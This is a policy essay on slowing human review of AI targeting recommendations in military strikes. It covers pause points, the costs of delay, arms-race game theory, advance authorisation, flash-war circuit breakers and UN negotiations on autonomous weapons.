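The evidence that patience reduces civilian deaths is mostly professional judgment. Stewart and Hinds quote a NATO handbook's advice that deliberate planning greatly reduces the chance of civilian casualties, along with similar guidance. Neither source compares similar strikes with and without a delay. Such a comparison would be difficult because commanders tend to wait when they safely can, so hurried strikes may have been riskier from the start.

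The main example cited for enforced pauses is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". This partly supports the argument that more time improves judgment, but the Americans had already followed the car for about eight hours before they struck it. The Air Force inspector general later attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias. The Americans kept interpreting what they saw as evidence of a bomb plot. Another hour with the same assumption probably would not have changed their minds, though several days of watching the driver's ordinary routine might have.

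### The triage trap

All of these pauses give people time to consider the options they are given. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, objects that the most important choice may come before the pause, when software determines which options reach a commander at all. Talbert calls this the "triage trap."

Suppose that software scores five buildings as possible command posts and displays only the highest-scoring one. A commander with ten minutes to examine that building may do so very carefully, but still can't compare it with the other four or learn that the software ranked "no command post in this area" a close second.

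Talbert argues that this is not automation bias, because the commander has not given too much weight to one visible option over another. The two overlap if automation bias is defined more broadly to include missing what a machine failed to flag. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Training a commander to be more sceptical of the displayed building won't reveal the ones the software left out. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show rival explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty.

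Talbert's own example suggests that people can sometimes escape the trap. In a training exercise, an AI was monitoring hotel surveillance video for one side. An opposing role-player slipped out of a side door with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the AI moved that camera down its list. Another sensor later suggested that he had left the building. An analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk.

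Extra time was useful there because the analyst also had access to the original video and a separate clue that something was missing. Without the clue, the analyst would have had little reason to rewind that camera's footage. A pause can give someone time to look for a hidden option, but it can't restore the option by itself.

Talbert also proposes safeguards for the moment of decision. The person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike, and questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. The system should hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment, and the decision-maker should give a one-sentence reason before authorising a strike.

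The experiments support some of these proposals better than others. Hiding the score is similar to making people answer first, but weaker, because the analyst still sees the recommendation. The one-sentence reason resembles the written reply that brought no clear benefit in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment. Talbert recognises that giving a reason could become a ritual, and that people under pressure will find ways around any of these measures.

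### A worked pause point

Here is how a military might combine these ideas for a planned strike on a building. The times are guesses that a real staff would have to test.

The pause starts whenever software nominates a building, even when the confidence score is high, because an outdated record can produce a high score for the wrong building. The reviewer must be someone who did not help nominate the target.

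| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer must do | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | A recent, dated image of the whole area, with no building highlighted | Record what each nearby building appears to be | 3 minutes |
| After the recommendation | The nominated building, the age of each piece of evidence, and the best rival explanation | Name the assumption that matters most and check it against a source the software did not use | 5 minutes |
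| Between approval and firing | Live video or the latest available image | Confirm that the building and the people around it have not changed in a way that affects the decision | None, but the check must be less than 5 minutes old when the weapon is released |

The first stage guards against anchoring. It also slightly reduces the triage trap, because the reviewer sees the neighbouring buildings before the software draws attention to one of them. At the second stage, the reviewer answers only one question about an assumption, since Ghosh and colleagues found no benefit from combining exercises. For a building on an old list, the assumption might be that it still belongs to the military, and the independent source might be a local map or a website.

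The clock sets only a minimum time, and the second stage does not end until the reviewer has checked the assumption. If no independent source is available, the building stays off the strike list until there is one. If the reviewer's description from the first stage conflicts with the software's label, or if the weapon could damage a nearby school or hospital, the case goes to a more senior officer and a lawyer. The reviewer needs one click to approve, refuse or ask for more information, and the weapon does not fire if nobody responds.

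The last check puts the burden on the system. A crew with a clear view of an unchanged scene would lose a few seconds. If the strike is delayed by two hours, the old check expires and someone has to look again.

Only the commander responsible for the strike may waive the eight minutes, and only when people are in immediate danger from the building, for example because someone inside is firing at them. The waiver covers one building, and the commander must record the reason. The last look is still required if live video is available. A target that may soon escape is a harder case, and the decision depends on what the military would lose by waiting. A long queue of targets never justifies a waiver, because the military can shorten the queue or assign more reviewers.

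An officer from outside the unit would review each waiver within a day. If commanders waived the pause for most buildings, the military would have to change either the rule or the conditions it asked them to work under.

To find out whether the pause helps, the military could give three groups of reviewers the same set of nominations, some sound and some deliberately wrong. The first group would follow its normal procedure. The second would get the extra images, sources and questions but could approve at any time. The third would get the same extra material and also have to wait out the minimum times. If the second group rejected as many of the planted errors as the third, and approved as many of the sound nominations, the military could drop the minimum times and keep the extra material.

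## What does slowing down cost, and how can the cost be reduced?

How much a force loses by pausing depends on how long the pause is compared with how long the opportunity lasts. It loses very little by spending eight minutes checking a building that will still be a command post tomorrow, but eight minutes may be too long if the target is a missile launcher that is about to drive away.

### How many targets a pause loses

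Suppose opportunities to act last *T* on average and vanish at a constant rate. A launcher that has been parked for an hour is then just as likely to leave in the next minute as one that has just arrived. A pause of length *τ* loses this share of the opportunities:

1 − exp(−*τ*/*T*)

| Average life of an opportunity, *T* | 10-second pause | 1-minute pause | 8-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
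| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 1.7% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 0.05% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

A ten-second pause makes a military miss more than 300 times as many targets when opportunities last a minute as when they last six hours. A military that used the same length of pause for every kind of target would therefore either miss most of its fleeting targets or barely slow its planned strikes.

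Assuming a constant rate is reasonable for targets that leave for reasons the attacker can't see, but wrong for an incoming missile, which arrives at a fixed time. The captain who has 53 seconds to decide could lose the ship by pausing for 60. A 40-second pause would still leave time to fire, though with less chance of a second shot if the first missed.

The formula can also overstate the harm from pausing. If an aircraft needs twenty minutes to reach the building, a reviewer can do the eight-minute check during the flight without adding any delay. A target that gets away may turn up again the next day. But some losses are worse than a missed target, because a launcher that escapes may fire on a city before it is found again.

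### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *W* be the number of wrongful strikes that a pause prevents and *H* the average harm each would have done. Let *R* be the number of rightful strikes it loses and *V* the average value of each. The pause is worth having if

*W* × *H* > *R* × *V*,

or in other words if *H*/*V* is greater than *R*/*W*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Without a pause, reviewers would approve 1,000 strikes, 50 of them wrongful. An eight-minute pause leads them to stop 20 of those 50. It also makes them reject 2% of the rightful targets that are still there, because people who check harder also tend to doubt some good advice. The wrongful targets are homes, which don't move, so the delay alone prevents none of the wrongful strikes.

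| Average life of a rightful target | Rightful strikes lost to delay | Rightful strikes wrongly rejected | Wrongful strikes prevented | Break-even *H*/*V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 21 | 19 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 119 | 17 | 20 | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 523 | 9 | 20 | 27 |

If targets last six hours, the pause is worthwhile as long as the average wrongful strike does more than twice as much harm as a rightful one does good. That ratio seems easy to accept when the wrongful strikes kill families and the rightful ones destroy trucks. If targets last ten minutes, the harm would have to be 27 times the good. It might be, but a commander whose rightful targets were launchers firing on a city could reasonably disagree.

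Nobody can measure *H* and *V* precisely, and the law doesn't let commanders trade them freely. No number of destroyed trucks makes it lawful to bomb a family home on purpose. But every force makes some mistakes, and by deciding how long its reviewers get, it accepts some ratio of wrongful strikes to lost opportunities, even if nobody has calculated that ratio.

A military could at least estimate *W* by planting errors in an exercise. *W* would probably be close to zero if reviewers had nothing new to check during the pause.

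### The side that slows alone

The enemy may also use the time that a force spends deliberating. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Elise Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues that advantage is moving to forces that can coordinate on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere at "computational speed". If she is right, a force that slows down when its enemy does not may be beaten before it benefits from better judgment.

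This objection can be written as a game between two sides, A and B, that each choose to slow down or hurry. Let *g* be what a side gains by being faster than its enemy, and suppose the enemy loses the same amount. Let *c* be the harm that a side does to itself by hurrying, for example by shooting down its own pilots or starting a clash it didn't want. Finally, let *e* be the harm it suffers from mistakes the enemy makes in a hurry. If *g* = 3, *c* = 1 and *e* = 1, the results are as follows, with A's first:

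| | B slows | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A hurries | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

A does better by hurrying whether B slows down or hurries, since 2 is better than 0 and −2 is better than −4. The same is true of B, so both hurry and get −2, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on *g* being larger than *c*. If *g* were only 0.5, A would get −0.5 by hurrying against a slow enemy and −1.5 by slowing against a fast one. Slowing would then be better whatever B did, though a fast enemy would still gain a little from it.

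The strength of the competitive objection therefore depends on the kind of combat. In missile defence *g* is very large, because a ship that waits too long may be sunk. For planned strikes on buildings that remain useful targets for six hours on average, an eight-minute pause loses about 2% of the targets, which is unlikely to decide a war. A force could add this pause to its planned strikes without the enemy's agreement and keep its missile defences fast.

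Commanders may still hurry too much because *g* is easier to see than *c*. They learn about an escaped launcher the same afternoon, while the findings on a wrongful strike may still not be public nine months later. A government that cares less about civilians on the other side will also put *c* lower and hurry in more situations. Courts, allies and journalists can raise *c* by making wrongful strikes more damaging to the side that carries them out.

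Annett suggests keeping people involved in decisions but moving their authority between positions in, on and "near" the loop as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. A person near the loop would influence how the software frames choices and when it may act. Different kinds of combat do need different arrangements, but her essay gives no case in which a force won because it decided faster. And if people move further from individual decisions whenever the tempo rises, their supervision will be weakest when the machines are busiest.

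### Gillespie's limits on the machine

Tony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, has proposed building limits into the weapon. His *Good Practice for the Development of Autonomous Weapons* (2020) calls for new approaches to buying and using highly autonomous weapons so that they comply with the law. Enemark takes from it the idea of "built-in limitations" on AI and gives the example of capping data-processing speed so that operators are less likely to be overwhelmed.

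Gillespie's *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) describes a more selective version. Each part of the system, human or machine, has an "authorised power", meaning the only actions it may take without asking the part above it. Before a machine acts, it predicts the consequences of its options and ranks them. If the effect is doubtful or would exceed a set limit, it refers the action and its justification to the human leader. If it finds no safe action, it goes into a fail-safe mode and informs the rest of the system. Gillespie also argues that a well-designed team must leave people with workloads that allow "considered decisions".

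The pilot in the earlier example can check only two of the five targets that the drones propose each minute. Suppose that the other three are radars guiding missiles at the jet, and that the pilot's commander has authorised the drones to attack such radars within a certain area. The drones attack the three radars immediately, and the pilot has just enough time to check the other two targets. Pausing only for decisions that need a person causes much less delay than slowing every decision.

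The machine must detect when it has reached the limits of its authority, which is difficult. If the software misidentifies an airliner's radar as a missile battery's with high confidence, it won't refer the case to anyone. Limits on place and time are more reliable than limits on target type because they depend on a clock and a position sensor rather than on identifying the target, though an enemy can interfere with satellite navigation.

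Enemark objects that deliberately slowing AI "could clash with operational imperatives to outpace an enemy's decisions". This objection is strongest against a general speed limit on a drone in air combat and weaker against Gillespie's selective limits, which let the machine act fast wherever someone has already approved the action.

Enemark recommends that drones remain controllable by people without brain-computer interfaces, which also seems to require something like Gillespie's proposal. If five drones produce more than an unaided pilot can check, the air force must slow them, give them narrower tasks or send fewer of them.

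### Deciding before the engagement

Letting the drones attack radars within a set area is advance authorisation, which moves deliberation to a time when delay does less harm. Militaries have long done this. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, that air defence systems operating within set control parameters have protected UK forces from time-sensitive attacks for decades.

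Among the usual limits, the one on target type determines what the weapon may attack, while those on area and duration reduce the chance that a civilian strays into its path. If fishing boats enter a stretch of sea at an average rate of one per 100 square kilometres per hour, a captain who authorises automatic fire over 50 square kilometres for half an hour should expect 0.25 boats, with about a 22% chance that at least one enters. Over 400 square kilometres for six hours, the captain should expect 24 boats.

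A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage if the other limits fail. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, includes all four limits. It also calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that can destroy or disable themselves.

The ICRC wants a stricter limit on target type. At the group's last session, in August and September 2026, the ICRC's delegate asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A school that soldiers are using as a barracks is a military objective only because of that use, and it may stop being one when they leave. A decision made in advance about a tank is less likely to go out of date.

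### The duty to call off an attack

Facts can still change after the captain has decided. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers a similar duty binding on everyone under customary law.

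Article 57 leaves unclear to whom the change must become apparent. Its requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians counts against a very literal reading, under which a commander would benefit from having nobody watch, since nothing would then become apparent to anyone.

At the other extreme, the duty can't require that every shot be stoppable until it lands, because nobody can recall an artillery shell and the law doesn't ban artillery. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two of the gunner's decision, and the facts have far more time to change when a drone circles over a town for six hours looking for targets. It makes sense to expect more monitoring from the attacker as the time between decision and strike grows.

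At the expert group's last session, some states supported wording that would keep people able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It also thought the wording implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising every stage.

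Singapore is right about the individual missile, but the captain can still supervise the authorisation to fire automatically. Suppose the captain switched on automatic fire because no civilian flights were due in the sector before two o'clock. If air traffic control then reports a diverted airliner twelve minutes away, an officer can switch the system back to manual in a few seconds. This supervision doesn't delay any shots while automatic fire is on. It only requires the captain to write down the facts that justified the authorisation, and someone to keep checking them.

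Singapore and the United Kingdom also stressed that the law requires attackers to judge expected effects, and Singapore added that it doesn't require perfect prediction. This is a good defence of deciding in advance, but it doesn't address the separate duty to call off an attack when the prediction turns out to be wrong.

The ICRC took a middle position. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. On that view, a captain could authorise the defence of one ship for half an hour, but a general who authorised attacks on any tank in a country for a month would have trouble claiming to have considered the circumstances of each attack.

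Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) likewise reject a single rule for all weapons. They criticise a Dutch approach that would leave a weapon unrestrained after deployment, especially where civilians are present. But they think it would be excessive to demand the same control over missile defences as over weapons that search for targets in towns. Milder control may be enough for some defensive systems and very limited environments.

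Advance authorisation is much harder to justify when time is not short. A list of buildings to strike already consists of decisions that people made in advance, and the problem in Minab was that nobody corrected an old one. A military striking buildings usually has time to check them again, so it has little reason to rely on old information.

### Flash wars and circuit breakers

If both sides slow down, neither gains an advantage, and they could also prevent a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to one another so quickly that a small incident becomes a battle before any leader knows about it.

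Imagine two countries whose armed drones patrol the same border and respond to an attack within five seconds. One drone misidentifies a flare as a missile and fires. After a minute, the two sides have made about twelve moves. If a minister first hears of the incident after ten minutes, the two sides have already made about 120 moves. No war has started like this, so the fear that one could rests on analogy, with slight support from the RAND war game in which machines wrongly treated a withdrawal as a chance to advance.

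The analogy is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Regulators found that one large automated sale of futures (contracts to trade at a later date) had set off rapid selling by other programs. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in those futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, their price steadied and soon began to rise. Stock markets use longer pauses, known as circuit breakers, for larger falls. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for fifteen minutes.

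Scharre, who has done much to popularise the comparison between financial markets and war, points out that war has no referee to call a time-out. A stock exchange can halt all trading at once because every trade passes through its computers. No one has that power over two armies, and a missile already in flight cannot be paused. A circuit breaker that stopped only one side would leave that side defenceless.

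Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did after the flash crash by cancelling many of the trades made at absurd prices, whereas a military can't undo an air strike. Traders all see the same share price, so they know when it has fallen by 7%, but two armies in a confused clash may not agree on who fired first.

Circuit breakers don't always work in markets either. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Soldiers who expected a compulsory pause might have a similar reason to fire first.

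A country could still install a circuit breaker on its own side by capping the number of engagements. If each country's software in the border example had to stop for a human decision after two shots, the clash would end after four moves. A two-shot cap would be reckless for a ship facing thirty missiles, but a border patrol could usually withdraw after two shots while someone found out what was happening. Even if only one country had the cap, its drones would stop adding to the exchange.

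### Checking that the other side has slowed down

Countries in a prisoner's dilemma need to know whether the other side is keeping its promise, which is hard when the promise is a delay built into software. An inspector can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but the same drone can run with a ten-second pause today and without one tomorrow. Even an inspector who has read all the code can't be sure that the same code will be running in a month. Few militaries would let a rival read it anyway, partly because the length of the pause would show the rival how long it has to act.

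In 1994 the American and Russian presidents made a similar unverifiable promise when they agreed to stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check the other's guidance computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement may have improved relations, but it gave neither government a reason to be less prepared for an attack.

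Physical delays are easier to check. If a country stores its drones and their munitions in separate buildings, inspectors can visit both, and arming the drones takes hours. Separate storage would make a surprise attack harder, but it can't provide a ten-second pause once the drones are in the air.

An agreement to keep armed drones at a distance may be more promising. If two navies kept theirs at least ten kilometres from each other's ships, a crew would have 200 seconds to ask questions about a drone that crossed the line at 50 metres per second, though less if the drone launched a missile from the line. Each crew could see on radar whether the other side was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar kind of agreement in 1972. It barred their ships from simulating attacks on each other, and captains could see for themselves whether the other side was following it.

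Verification matters less where each side benefits from slowing down whatever the other does. A country that reviews its target lists carefully because it doesn't want to bomb schools has no reason to stop when it learns that its enemy is careless.

### What governments have agreed

The UN expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of talks. It contains "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning provisions that states could later turn into a treaty or something weaker. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough but considers the report's definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems a mixed success.

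Under that definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons and other technology and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Sari is concerned that the parts need only operate together. In a network where several sensors might find a target and several weapons might attack it, the combination that counts as the weapon could change from one attack to the next.

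The definition depends on what a system can do, which matters for pause points. On a literal reading, a drone that can attack without approval is an autonomous weapon even if its owner has switched on a setting that makes it wait for approval. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair also said on the last day that limiting a system to a class of targets doesn't take it outside the definition. The chair distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.

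None of the published drafts gives people a minimum time to decide. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would have prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also asked states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". In the last week, the ICRC's delegate noted that the proposed measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or period of operation. The delegate said states should therefore not weaken the measures further or treat them as optional. By then the text no longer included a cap on the number of engagements, and several states wanted it restored. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that states must meet all together.

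The word order also changed, to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because it thought the old phrase suggested continuous control by a person. Turkey agreed to join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. It also read the text as allowing a system to act on its own within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Advance authorisation therefore has considerable support, but states agree much less on how closely someone must watch the system afterwards.

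American policy doesn't set a minimum time for "appropriate" judgment. A 2023 State Department declaration on military AI, which Enemark quotes, says that trained personnel should be able to make "context-informed judgments". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that in March 2026 the American delegation to the UN talks refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this was too weak. An officer who does their best in twenty seconds has acted in good faith, but may not have had time to find out who lives in the house being targeted.

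States discussed the matter again at a week-long conference in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules for these weapons. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. The talks operate by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified the underlying convention can prevent an agreement.

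Even a binding treaty might not help the reviewers who are most needlessly rushed. The agreed definition covers systems that can attack without a human operator's intervention. Software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it, even if the officer who approves the targets has very little time.
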